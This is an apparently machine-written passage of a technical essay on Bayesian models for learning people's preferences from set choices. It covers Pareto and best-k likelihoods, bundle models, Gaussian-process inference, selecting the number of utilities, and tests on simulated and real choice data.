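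Benavoli and Azzimonti show the effect in a simulation. An imaginary person chooses among cupcakes that differ only in butter content, and she has two hidden utility functions, which could stand for taste and softness. The simulation uses 60 amounts of butter and 200 random sets of three cupcakes. When she follows the Pareto rule and the learner uses the Pareto likelihood, the two fitted curves agree with the true ones and cross near the middle of the range. When she follows the pseudo-rational rule instead, the Pareto likelihood produces curves that no longer cross there, and Benavoli and Azzimonti call the fitted model biased. The pseudo-rational likelihood recovers the true curves from the same choices.

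This result comes from one simulated person, and the crossing point is a rough measure of success. Adding the same number to one whole curve leaves every factor in both formulas unchanged, so only the prior determines how high each curve sits and therefore where they cross. The shapes of the curves, or the share of new choices each model predicts correctly, would be a better test. The result also suggests that the extra answers in the pseudo-rational formula do little harm when the person never gives them.

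The opposite mistake, using the pseudo-rational likelihood for someone who follows the Pareto rule, mostly wastes information. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe the pseudo-rational likelihood as more general but less informative, and recommend the Pareto likelihood for people who follow the Pareto rule. Suppose a Pareto shopper keeps the fast laptop and the light one and rejects a third on ten occasions, and the learner wants to know whether the third has the old laptop's utilities or the middling one's. The Pareto likelihood favours the old laptop's utilities by about 630 to 1, while the pseudo-rational likelihood favours them by only about 5 to 1.

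## Selecting a fixed number of options, or every option that is good enough

When a person takes two snacks and leaves a third, the host may have told her to take two, she may take anything she likes well enough, or she may want something salty to go with something sweet. Each explanation needs only one utility function, so she may not be weighing several criteria. But each gives a different likelihood for her choice and implies something different about the snack she left.

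### The best k

Suppose the host asks for her two favourites. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of logit picks, so it gives a probability for each order in which she could have picked them. The learner observes only the pair, so it adds the probabilities of the two possible orders. Each snack x has a weight v(x) = e^(βu(x)), and in this example the weights are 3 for the brownie, 2 for the crisps and 1 for the apple.

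- Brownie first, then crisps: 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3
- Crisps first, then brownie: 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/4

She therefore takes the brownie and the crisps with probability 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12. She takes the brownie and the apple with probability 4/15, and the crisps and the apple with probability 3/20. The three probabilities sum to 1.

If she picks k options, there are k! orders to add up, and for k = 20 that is more than 10^18. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, replace the sum with a single integral. In the race behind the logit model, each option's event happens at a rate equal to its weight, and her answer is the brownie and the crisps if both of their events come before the apple's. If the first event among the rejected options comes at time t, each kept option x has already had its event with probability 1 − e^(−v(x)t). Averaging over t gives

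P(C(A) is the best k) = ∫ Π (1 − z^(v(o)/V)) dz,

where z runs from 0 to 1, the product runs over the kept options o, and V is the total weight of the rejected options. In the example this is the integral of (1 − z³)(1 − z²), or 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 + 1/6 = 7/12 again.

One of the older methods that Ma and colleagues compare with theirs uses a lower bound that takes less computation. It multiplies k! by the kept options' shares of the total weight, as if she could pick the same snack twice. Here that gives 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3, well below 7/12.

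As with a single pick, adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the choice probabilities, so her two favourites could be delicious or barely edible. This matters when people decide how many options to pick. Ma and colleagues suggest using their method for clicks on a page of recommendations, treating every clicked item as better than every unclicked one. But if a user clicks on nothing, the method treats this as picking the best zero options, which has probability 1 whatever her utilities are, so the learner can't infer that the page was bad.

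### Everything above a standard

If the host instead asks her to take every snack she would enjoy, she can judge each one separately against a standard, τ. In the logit version, she accepts x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − τ))), and in the probit version with probability Φ((u(x) − τ)/σ). Writing F for either formula, the likelihood is

Π F(u(o) − τ) × Π [1 − F(u(v) − τ)],

with one factor for each kept option o and one for each rejected option v. If the odds of accepting the brownie, crisps and apple are 3, 2 and 1 to 1, she accepts them with probabilities 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. The probability that she takes only the brownie and the crisps is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. She can also take nothing, with probability 1/24. The probabilities of all 2ⁿ answers add up to 1 for any n, so this likelihood needs no correction.

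The question can also specify how good an option must be to be selected. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026), each voter's utilities are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and voters report every candidate whose utility reaches a given level. With several levels, voters sort the candidates into bands. If a voter makes no mistakes and puts a candidate in the band between 0.25 and 0.5, the learner has both a lower and an upper limit on the candidate's utility.

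A simpler version ignores how far an option is from the standard, just as the lapse model ignores the size of the utility gap. *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (2022) gives each voter a probability p of approving a correct answer and a probability q of approving an incorrect one. The same formula works for snacks that do or don't meet a standard. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, taking a snack multiplies the odds that it meets the standard by 4.5, and leaving it divides them by 8. Leaving a snack is stronger evidence here because the person is more likely to take one that fails the standard than to leave one that meets it.

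All these formulas assume that a person decides on each option independently, and this is their weak point. *Learning Real-Life Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model in which each candidate has its own approval probability, and voters approve each candidate independently, to data from 271 real votes on how to spend public budgets. A single model of this kind rarely fitted well, but mixtures of several did. We would expect this if the voters fall into groups with different tastes, so it doesn't show that one person's decisions depend on each other.

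A person's standard can vary from day to day, though. Suppose she accepts each of ten equally good snacks with probability 0.9 on generous days and 0.5 on fussy days, and half her days are fussy. She accepts 70% of snacks overall, but rejects all ten about 80 times as often as someone who accepts each independently with probability 0.7. A learner who assumes a fixed standard will treat one fussy day as ten separate pieces of evidence against the snacks.

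### Bundles

Both models assume that a snack's value doesn't depend on which others she takes. Aarts, Shmoys and Coy (2023), in *An Interpretable Determinantal Choice Model for Subset Selection*, give the example of a toothbrush and toothpaste, which may be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. An electric toothbrush and an ordinary one are probably worth less together than the sum of theirs.

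The usual approach applies multinomial logit to whole bundles. If S is a bundle, its utility is

V(S) = Σ (u(x) − τ) + W(S),

where the sum runs over the items in S and W(S) is a correction for how they interact. The probability of choosing S is e^(βV(S)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible bundles, including the empty one. When every correction is zero, the formula reduces to separate accept-or-reject decisions. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 the denominator is (1 + 3)(1 + 2)(1 + 1) = 24, and the brownie and crisps have probability (3 × 2)/24 = 1/4, as before.

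Ten items have 1,023 nonempty bundles, so estimating a separate correction for each one takes a great deal of data. Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *A Discrete Choice Model for Subset Selection*, allow corrections for only a limited number of bundles. Their data include purchases from a bakery and from Walmart, grocery orders from Instacart and the music genres people listen to on LastFM. The bakery data contain 75,000 purchases from 50 items, according to *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017). Benson and colleagues proved that finding the best set of bundles to correct is NP-hard, meaning that no known fast algorithm solves every case, so they use shortcuts such as correcting the bundles people choose most often.

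In *Multi-Purchase Behavior*, Tulabandhula, Sinha and Patidar (2020) refitted this model to several of the same datasets, after limiting every purchase to at most two items. One dataset records which of 66 Walmart departments shoppers bought from. They fitted the model to 80% of its 73,780 purchases and tested it on the rest.

| Number of corrected bundles | Log-likelihood on the test purchases |
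|---|---|
| 0 | −82,210 |
| 12 | −79,961 |
| 643 | −76,208 |
| 1,287 | −78,222 |

Twelve corrections gave more than a third of the improvement that 643 gave, so a few combinations account for much of the interaction. Correcting every observed pair made the predictions worse because many of those corrections fitted chance patterns.

Tulabandhula and colleagues prefer a model with a correction for every pair, which scored −69,024 on the same test. But Benson's model can fit the training data equally well when it has a correction for every observed pair. Yet it scored much lower even on the training data, so at least part of the difference must come from how they fitted it. They also object that Benson's model gives independent noise to bundles that share an item, although a tempting brownie should make every bundle with a brownie more attractive. This is the red bus/blue bus problem, and their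 own model has it too, because it is also a logit over bundles.

Aarts and colleagues use a correction that only penalises similarity. It multiplies the weight of a pair of items by 1 − s², where s is their similarity, between 0 and 1. If s = 0, the person decides on each item separately. If s = 1, the person never takes both, and the model becomes multinomial logit with the extra option of taking nothing.

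### One selection, four readings

Suppose a muffin replaces the apple, and she takes the brownie and the crisps but leaves the muffin. How strongly does this suggest that she dislikes muffins?

Let β = 1, and let the brownie and the crisps each be 3 units above her standard. The muffin is either also 3 units above her standard or 3 units below it. The dominance reading uses the Pareto likelihood with fresh errors, σ = 1, and two criteria, with each option's utility the same on both. In the bundle reading, she never wants both a brownie and a muffin.

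| Reading | Probability of her answer if the muffin is as good | Probability if it is far worse | Evidence that it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above a standard | 0.04 | 0.86 | 20 to 1 |
| Best two | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3 to 1 |
| Dominance | 0.22 | 0.50 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Bundle | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.9 to 1 |

If she takes every snack above a standard, leaving the muffin is strong evidence that it isn't good enough, because she would take a good muffin 95% of the time. If she had to pick two of the three, leaving the muffin suggests only that the other two were better. She had to leave one, so the evidence against the muffin can't exceed 3 to 1, however bad it is. Under dominance, where she leaves a snack only if another is better on both criteria, she must have judged the brownie or the crisps better than the muffin on both. But small errors often produce that judgement when the snacks are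 equally good. If she was choosing a bundle, she may love muffins but not want more cake with the other snacks she chose.

The readings also imply different things about the snacks she took. If all three snacks were 3 units below her standard instead of 3 units above it, her answer would be 20 times less likely under the first reading. Its likelihood would not change under the best-two and dominance readings, which depend only on how the snacks compare with each other.

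### How the question decides the model

The instructions a person was given often show which reading of their choices is right. "Choose your two favourites" calls for the best-k likelihood. "Tick everything you would be happy to eat" calls for a model with a standard for what is good enough, and "pack yourself a lunch" calls for a bundle model. "Cross out anything that another snack beats in every way" asks directly about dominance.

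The instruction "Take as many as you like" doesn't settle how to interpret a person's choices, which also depends on what happens to the chosen options. In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, participants received only one bundle, so they had no reason to choose two bundles for how well they went together.

People may also select every option they think might be correct, rather than every option they like enough. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) studies voters who do this. A voter who approves only one answer is probably surer than one who approves five, so the paper's method gives smaller selections more weight. On three image-labelling datasets, this method identified the correct answer better than counting all approvals equally.

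The same answers can support different conclusions when the question does not determine which model applies. *On the model dependence of majority preference relations* (Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley, 2002) gives an example with 65 voters who may approve any number of three candidates. Twenty approve only A, ten only B and ten only C. One approves A and B, four approve A and C, and five approve B and C. The other 15 approve all three or none.

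One model assumes that voters prefer every candidate they approve to every candidate they don't, and are otherwise indifferent. Under this model, A beats B by 24 votes to 15 and C by 21 to 15. The other, which Regenwetter and colleagues call the size-independent model, comes from Falmagne and Regenwetter (1996). It assumes that each voter ranks all the candidates, decides separately how many to approve, and approves that many from the top. Half of those who approve one candidate choose A, so A must come first in half of all rankings. Half of those who approve two leave A out, so A must come last in the other half. A therefore ties with both B and C.

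### Data that can tell the models apart

The learner can test the models by changing which options are available. Suppose the muffin is as good as the other two snacks and the brownie runs out. Under the same assumptions as before, the models predict the following chances that she takes the muffin.

| Reading | With the brownie | Without the brownie |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above a standard | 95% | 95% |
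| Best two | 67% | 100% |
| Dominance | 65% | 75% |
| Bundle | 49% | 95% |

If two items go together, removing one can make a person less likely to choose the other, which none of the first three readings allows. Vasilyev, Maier and Seifert (2025), in *Assortment Optimization Given Basket Shopping Behavior Using the Ising Model*, give the example of Walmart, which cut 15% of its inventory in 2009. Its sales then fell for seven straight quarters, reportedly because shoppers took their whole shopping lists elsewhere, and by April 2011 it had restored 8,500 products. The weak economy may have contributed, but a retailer that assumed shoppers decide on each product separately would have expected to lose only the sales of the products it removed.

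Offering a single snack is an even simpler test. Someone who chooses by a standard can turn it down, whereas the best-k and dominance rules require her to take it.

More answers about the same choice set may not distinguish these models, so the learner needs to see how choices change when the set changes. Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter (2004) prove in *The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings* that the size-independent model can reproduce every pattern of choices that the rival latent scale model can produce. It can also reproduce separate accept-or-reject decisions. In the example with acceptance probabilities of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, some distribution over rankings, combined with a separate choice of how many snacks to take, gives all eight answers exactly the same probabilities as the accept-or-reject decisions do.

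A learner who doesn't know the person's instructions can draw the wrong conclusion even from varied choice sets. Someone with a single ranking who must keep two options will keep both from every pair and reject only her least favourite of any three. The shopper who rejects the middling laptop under the pseudo-rational rule makes exactly the same choices. Best-k choices always satisfy the Chernoff and Aizerman conditions, so some list of utility functions will explain them. The learner may therefore infer conflicting criteria when the person was only following instructions.

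## Computing the posterior and testing it on data

To learn from a person's choices, the learner has to combine the set likelihood with a prior. This takes much more computation with several utility functions than it did for ranking three snacks.

### One prior for each utility

Benavoli and colleagues give each of the d utility functions an independent Gaussian process prior. The kernel has a *lengthscale* for each feature of the options, which sets how much the feature must change before the utilities of two laptops become almost unrelated. A very long lengthscale means the feature hardly matters. They fix the overall scale of the utilities at 1 and estimate σ, because choices only determine how large the utilities are relative to the noise.

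By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

p(u₁) × … × p(u_d) × Π p(C(A) | u₁, …, u_d) ÷ Z,

with one likelihood factor for each choice set. Z, the *evidence*, is the average of the likelihood over the prior. For three snacks, Z was a sum of six terms. For 50 laptops and two utilities, it is an integral over 100 unknown numbers, and trying just ten values of each would take 10^100 evaluations.

When people compare two options at a time using one utility, the posterior under probit is a normal distribution multiplied by Φ terms. Statisticians call this a skew Gaussian process, and a program can sample from it efficiently. The factors of the set likelihood subtract products of Φ terms from 1, so the set likelihood isn't a plain product of Φ terms. When a shopper keeps two laptops out of three, multiplying out the likelihood of that choice gives nine terms, some of them negative. Fifty such choices give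 9^50 terms, or about 5 × 10^47, so the learner needs an approximation.

### Swapping the labels

Models with one utility often use the *Laplace approximation*, which finds the peak of the posterior and replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same peak and curvature there. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, use it to learn from people who keep any number of images from a set. Their likelihood has one utility and is the logit version of accepting everything above a standard, with the empty answer ruled out. Its logarithm never curves upwards, so the posterior has a single peak.

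This fails with several utilities. Swapping u₁ and u₂ leaves every probability in the set likelihood unchanged, so the likelihood can't determine which utility is speed and which is lightness. Statisticians call this *label switching*. If a shopper keeps both the fast laptop and the light one, it is equally likely that u₁ favours the fast laptop and u₂ the light one, or the reverse. If each utility separates the laptops by σ, the likelihood is 0.73 under either explanation. Halfway between these explanations, both utilities rate the laptops as equal, and the likelihood is 0.50. If both utilities favour the fast laptop by σ, the likelihood is 0.27.

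The halfway point is therefore like a mountain pass, where the ground rises towards a peak on either side and falls in the other two directions. A bell curve must fall in every direction from its centre, so none fits there. There are d! ways to label d utilities, so each peak has up to d! copies.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the Laplace approximation is not well defined for this model. This is a little too strong, since a program that found a peak of the posterior could still fit a Gaussian to it. But the standard algorithms rely on the log-likelihood never curving upwards, and they can fail when it does.

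### Variational inference

*Variational inference* searches for the bell curve that is closest to the posterior as a whole. For any bell curve q,

ln Z ≥ (average log-likelihood under q) − KL(q, prior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The difference between the two sides is exactly KL(q, posterior), so raising the right-hand side brings q closer to the posterior. The program needs averages of the log-likelihood but not its curvature at a peak. Since the right-hand side also approximates ln Z, the same search can set the lengthscales and σ.

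The posterior still has several peaks, but the search settles on one of them. KL(q, posterior) is large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so once the peaks are well separated, a narrow curve around one peak has a lower KL than a wide curve that also covers the region between peaks. Ignoring the other peaks doesn't affect predictions, because they differ only in which utility is called u₁, which u₂, and so on. But because this numbering is arbitrary, someone has to look at which laptops score highly on u₁ to find out whether it is speed.

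A bell curve over two utilities for each of 200 options has 80,200 variances and covariances. Benavoli and colleagues save computation with a formula that needs only one covariance parameter per option for each utility, or 400 in total. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the model also needs some parameters for the correlation between utilities. In the 2021 version, Benavoli and colleagues used variational inference only to set the kernel. They then drew samples from the posterior with elliptical slice sampling, a simulation method that doesn't force the posterior into a bell curve.

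### Predicting a new choice

To predict a choice from a new set, the learner draws many samples of the utility functions from the approximate posterior. It computes the likelihood of each possible answer under each sample, then averages these likelihoods over the samples. The Gaussian process supplies utilities for laptops the shopper has never seen.

Averaging gives more cautious predictions than using the best guess alone. Suppose the best guess is that laptop x beats laptop y by σ on both speed and lightness. If the learner were certain of this, it would predict a 71% chance of keeping only x and a 27% chance of keeping both, as calculated earlier. If each gap instead has a standard deviation of σ, the chances become 58% and 36%. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the same kind of prediction to study AI systems that defer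 to people.

### Computing costs

For each utility, the program has to store and invert a matrix with one row and one column for every option in the data. The standard way of inverting it takes eight times as long when the number of options doubles.

The program must also compute the likelihood of every choice. If a person keeps k of n options, this involves k(k − 1)/2 pairs of kept options and k(n − k) pairs of a kept and a rejected option. Keeping one of ten involves 9 pairs, and keeping five of ten involves 35. The total is never more than n(n − 1)/2, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of choices and, at worst, with the square of the set size. Prediction is harder for large sets, because each extra option roughly doubles the number of possible answers.

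For large datasets, Benavoli and Azzimonti recommend using a random subset of the data at each step of the search. They did this when fitting a simpler pairwise model to 2.68 million preferences, which they derived from 50 people's film ratings. They also summarised the utility functions by their values at 800 representative points.

### How many utilities?

The learner usually doesn't know how many criteria a person has. Benavoli and colleagues fit the model with one utility, then two, and so on, and compare *leave-one-out* scores. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives each choice after learning from all the others. Computing it exactly would mean refitting the model once for every choice.

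A shortcut needs only one fit. Because the model was fitted to every choice, the posterior contains too few samples under which a given choice is improbable. The shortcut corrects this by weighting each sample by 1/p, where p is the likelihood of that choice under the sample. The weighted average of the likelihoods is then their harmonic mean, S ÷ Σ(1/p), where S is the number of samples. A single sample can dominate this average. For example, likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have a harmonic mean of 0.03. *Pareto smoothing* steadies the estimate by replacing the largest weights with values from a curve fitted to them.

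Benavoli and colleagues tested the score on a simulated person with two utilities, cos(2x) and −sin(2x), who follows the Pareto rule without error. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

| Utilities in the model | 50 sets of three | 50 sets of five | 150 sets of three | 150 sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −882 | −1,906 | −3,213 | −6,108 |
| 2 (true number) | −34 | −118 | −69 | −84 |
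| 3 | −42 | −134 | −80 | −95 |
| 4 | −50 | −152 | −91 | −109 |

The model with two utilities scores best every time. The much lower score with one utility is not very informative, because a single utility gives zero probability to keeping two options. Even one answer that keeps two options should make the score minus infinity, so it is presumably finite only because the software sets a numerical floor.

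Telling two utilities from three is harder. The true model leads by 8 to 16 points, and a lead of 8 means it gave the left-out choices a joint probability about 3,000 times higher. Its real lead is probably larger, because the likelihoods of all possible answers sum to further below 1 with two utilities than with three, which counts against the smaller model.

The method is less reliable with little data. In a similar simulation in the 2021 paper, the score picked the true number of utilities, two, in only 4 of 10 datasets of 30 choices. It picked three in another 4 and four in the remaining 2. With 50 choices it was right 6 times out of 10, and with 300 it was right every time. It never picked just one utility. Having too many utilities reduced prediction accuracy less than having too few. With 300 choices, the model with two utilities predicted 72% of new answers correctly, compared with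 65% for three utilities and 30% for one.

### Tests on choices generated by formula

Every test in the 2021 and 2023 papers used choices generated by a formula, even when the options came from real measurements. These tests can show how well a method recovers the Pareto rule from someone who follows it, but not whether people follow it.

The main alternative for choices of several options is a neural network. In *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020) train a network to give each option several utilities, then predict choices with the Pareto rule. Training penalises the network when another option dominates a chosen one or when no option dominates a rejected one.

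The network was tested on 14 standard optimisation problems with several criteria, using 40,960 choice sets of ten options for each. The score is the average of the share of kept options and the share of rejected options that the network predicts correctly. Random guessing scores 50%. The network scored over 90% on five of the problems. It had only two utilities, although some of the problems had five criteria.

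When Benavoli and colleagues repeated the test on ten problems and gave both models the right number of utilities, the Gaussian process model scored significantly higher. The network often failed to find utilities that fitted even its training data. In a simpler example with one true utility, a network with two utilities reached a different wrong answer from each of two random starting points. The network's utilities depend on its internal weights in a complicated way, whereas variational inference adjusts the utility of each training option directly. Both models assume the Pareto rule, so the result is about which is easier to fit and doesn't show which better describes people.

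The second test is about people who have conflicting criteria but must pick one option. Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic published a model in 2022 that learns how strongly a person prefers x to y as a function of both options, instead of using a utility function for single options. It can therefore represent cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In their simulation, each option has a hidden type, and the types of the two options determine which utility function the person uses to compare them. Two types give three utility functions, one for each combination, and the resulting picks can form a cycle.

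Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with three utility functions and generated two kinds of answer for the same pairs of options. In the forced answers, she picks whichever option is better on the utility function for that pair. In the free answers, she keeps one option if it is better on all three functions, and otherwise keeps both. They trained their own model on the free answers, and Chau's model and two others on the forced ones. Over 20 runs, their model predicted new answers most accurately. With only one utility function, their model was identical to Chu and Ghahramani's, and both beat Chau's.

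They conclude that it is better to let people say that two options are incomparable. That may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the models were predicting different kinds of answers. The forced answers were probably harder for any model to predict because, unlike the free answers, they depend on hidden types that the simulation assigned at random.

The third test used real measurements. In the AM dataset, the options are settings for a 3D printer, and the three utilities are the roughness, strength and elongation of the printed part. The other datasets include Jura (metals in soil), Slump (concrete) and Vehicle (car frames). The simulated person saw pairs of options and applied the Pareto rule to the three measurements.

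The rival models can't use an answer that keeps both options, so Benavoli and colleagues replaced each of these answers with a single option, either the one that was better on two of the three measurements or one chosen by coin toss.

| Dataset | Set-choice model | Chu and Ghahramani's model, majority | Chau's model, majority | Pairwise classifier, majority | All three rivals, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
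| AM | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73–0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The set-choice model did best everywhere except on Slump, where Chu and Ghahramani's single-utility model was more accurate with majority picks. A statistical test that treated differences of less than one percentage point as ties also favoured the set-choice model overall. The coin-toss results are much less informative because no model can predict a coin toss. Even with majority picks, the models were again predicting different answers. The leave-one-out score selected three utilities, the true number, in all five repetitions on all five datasets.

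In these tests, the same options could appear in both the training pairs and the test pairs. In a harder test in the 2021 paper, the model predicted choices from sets of three options that were not in the training data. Each dataset had two utilities. Benavoli and colleagues compared the results with those of an "oracle" trained on the measurements themselves.

| What the model learned from | Slump | Jura | Real-estate | Enb |
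|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 choices | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 300 choices | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| The measurements (oracle) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Most of these scores are far below those in the previous table, partly because a set of three options has seven possible answers and a pair has only three. Still, 300 choices brought the model within six percentage points of the oracle on every dataset. Much of the remaining error therefore comes from the difficulty of predicting how good a new option is, and would persist even if the person could report exact utilities.

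### Tests on choices people made

Far fewer tests involve people, and most of those use single picks. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) analyses two experiments by Manzini with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people picked a dress from every possible set of two, three or four dresses, drawn from a total of four. For 70.4% of them, a strict ranking explained all of that person's picks. In the other, 336 people picked from 16 sets drawn from five ponchos, and a ranking explained all of a person's picks for 50.3% of them.

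These figures are high, since someone picking at random would match a ranking only about 0.1% of the time in the first experiment and 0.002% in the second. But an error-free likelihood would still have failed for almost a third of one group and half of the other, after at most 16 picks per person.

Benavoli and Azzimonti used records of trips between Montreal and Toronto by train, plane, bus or car. They selected 679 trips that began or ended in a large city, all made by people with the same income level. They trained on 70% of these trips and predicted the mode chosen in the rest. Their likelihood treats each choice as a set of separate comparisons, one for each rejected mode, and uses a probit model for the probability that the chosen mode is preferred in each.

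A linear utility, in which each extra dollar or minute counts the same, predicted 84% of choices correctly. Time spent in the vehicle mattered most, and how often the service ran had no detectable effect. A flexible utility with a standard Gaussian process kernel raised accuracy to 90%. The set-choice model matched the pairwise model at 90%, because the two are equivalent when each traveller picks only one mode, as they did here. The results therefore support flexible utilities but do not test the Pareto rule. The model also learned a single utility function for many travellers, which may not describe any one of them.

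In an analysis of three other income groups, giving each group its own utility scale raised accuracy from 86% to 88%. Benavoli and Azzimonti suggest that the groups may differ in how close two options must be before people find them hard to tell apart.

Their only test with a person who could choose several options used one student and 50 pictures of ellipses. In each of 160 rounds, the student saw three pictures and chose those that were closest to a circle and best aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes. If the two criteria conflicted, the student could choose more than one. The model's only inputs were the pixels and the choices, and it used the pseudo-rational likelihood because nobody knew which rule the student was following.

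The model correctly predicted whether the student would keep or reject an ellipse 84% of the time. Predicting the whole answer is harder. If errors on the three ellipses were independent, the model would get all three right only about 59% of the time. Most of the model's errors involved ellipses that were almost equal on both criteria, where the student often chose wrongly too.

The model found two useful criteria without any description of them, which is encouraging. But the experimenters had told the student which criteria to use, so the test doesn't show that the model can discover people's own criteria. One student is also too few to show how often the method works.

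### Choosing the next set to show

A learner can also use the posterior to decide what to ask next. The 2021 paper considers a manufacturer whose staff can recognise good products but have never written down their criteria. The learner looks for better designs in four steps.

1. Fit the model to the choices so far, and estimate which of the existing designs no other design dominates.
2. Search for a new design that the person would probably keep alone if it were offered with all of those. The search uses an optimistic estimate of this probability, the top of its 95% range across posterior samples, so that designs with uncertain utilities get a chance.
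3. Show the new design with the four existing ones that it is most likely to dominate. Benavoli and colleagues limit the set to five because people struggle to compare more.
4. Add the answer to the data and repeat.

They tested this on six standard problems, again with choices generated by formula. Each run began with 20 random designs and seven choices from sets of five, followed by 80 rounds. ParEGO, the method used for comparison, was given the true value of every design on every criterion. On four problems, the choice-based method improved more slowly but approached ParEGO's results. On the other two it did better, which the paper attributes to a poor balance in ParEGO between trying new designs and refining good ones. Each round took a laptop 30 seconds to compute at the start and 180 seconds at the end, a long wait for someone answering questions.

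This procedure looks for good options rather than trying to learn as much as possible about the person's values. To do that, the learner should ask questions for which its posterior samples predict different answers. Suppose two utility functions are equally probable. If both predict that she will keep the brownie half the time, her answer provides no information about which is true. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but her answer provides 0.71 bits of information out of a possible 1. Houlsby and colleagues proposed this criterion for pairwise comparisons in 2011.

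Making the options can also take a lot of work. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the example of searching for the best avocado toast recipe, where someone has to make every toast. Its method reuses existing options as reference points. If each comparison after the first adds only one new toast, 50 comparisons need 51 toasts instead of 100.

Rajagopalan and colleagues tested a similar search with people. Each user has a target image in mind. In each of 50 rounds, the user sees four computer-generated images and picks the one or several closest to the target. The program then uses its posterior to find the most promising new image. It creates the next four images by moving different distances from the current best image towards the new one and adding random changes.

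Thirty volunteers then judged which methods had come closest to the target. The search guided by a person had a win rate of 71%. The next best method, at 32%, used the same search but replaced the person with an automatic measure of similarity to the target. This is good evidence that people's choices can guide such a search, although the comparison tests the final image, not the accuracy of the learned utility.

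The size of the set also mattered. The search's score for distance from the target, where lower is better, was 0.68 with pairs, 0.55 with sets of four, 0.54 with sets of six and 0.64 with sets of ten. Rajagopalan and colleagues think that people choose less reliably when comparing too many images. Sets of four may have done better than pairs partly because they show twice as many images in the same number of rounds. Rajagopalan and colleagues also report that the search can stall when all the images shown are about equally close to the target, because the user's choices then provide little guidance.

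## What choices cannot reveal, and the cost of a wrong error model

More choices make the learner's posterior narrower, but not always more accurate. If a woman sometimes takes the wrong snack by chance, this *random error* averages out over many choices, as long as the learner's model describes how often it happens. With *systematic error*, her choices depart from the model in the same direction every time, so more data only makes the learner surer of a wrong answer. Some questions also can't be answered from choice data, however much the learner has.

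### What unlimited data leaves open

Doubling both the woman's utilities and σ changes none of the choice probabilities. Even a learner who knew those probabilities exactly could therefore find out only how large her utilities are relative to the noise.

This does no harm while the noise stays the same, because the ranking of the snacks is the same at any scale, but it matters when the noise might change. Suppose she takes the brownie over the apple 84% of the time in the morning and 69% in the evening. Under probit, her choices fit equally well whether σ doubles by the evening because she is tired or the brownie's lead over the apple halves. If there is only one brownie a day, the first explanation makes it worth the same at either time, while the second makes it worth more in the morning.

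The time she takes to choose can help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard psychological model of how people choose between two options. Evidence builds up as a noisy running total that drifts at a rate v, the utility of x minus the utility of y. She chooses x if the total reaches b first and y if it reaches −b first, and a cautious person has a high b. The probability of choosing x is 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), which depends only on the product of b and v.

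A hasty person with a strong preference (b = 1, v = 1) and a cautious person with a weak one (b = 2, v = 0.5) both choose x 88% of the time. But the average decision takes (b/v) × tanh(bv), which is 0.76 units of time for the hasty person and 3.05 for the cautious one, so a learner who also records decision times can tell them apart. Even then, doubling v, b and the noise in the running total would not change the choices or the times. The model avoids this ambiguity by fixing the noise at 1 by convention.

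### Strength depends on the assumed noise

The learner also has to assume a shape for the noise. If she takes the brownie 84% of the time, the gap is σ under probit, but the same percentage implies a different gap under another noise distribution. If the noise is unusual enough, the learner can even get the direction of the preference wrong.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that choices reveal nothing about preferences unless the learner assumes something about the noise. Suppose a person values an apple 1 unit more than a brownie on four days out of five, and the brownie 9 units more than the apple on the fifth. On average she values the brownie 1 unit more, since (9 − 4 × 1)/5 = 1, yet she takes the apple 80% of the time. A learner that assumes symmetric noise will conclude that she prefers the apple, and will grow more certain as it sees more choices.

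One could reply that someone who likes the apple better on most days does prefer the apple. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define preference by average utility, which is the right measure if, for example, the learner must order the same snack for every day of the year.

They show that response times can reveal the direction of a preference without any assumption about the noise's shape. The result assumes only that people choose faster when the difference in utility they feel at that moment is larger. For each time limit, the learner counts only the choices made within it. If x is chosen more often than y under every time limit, x has the higher average utility.

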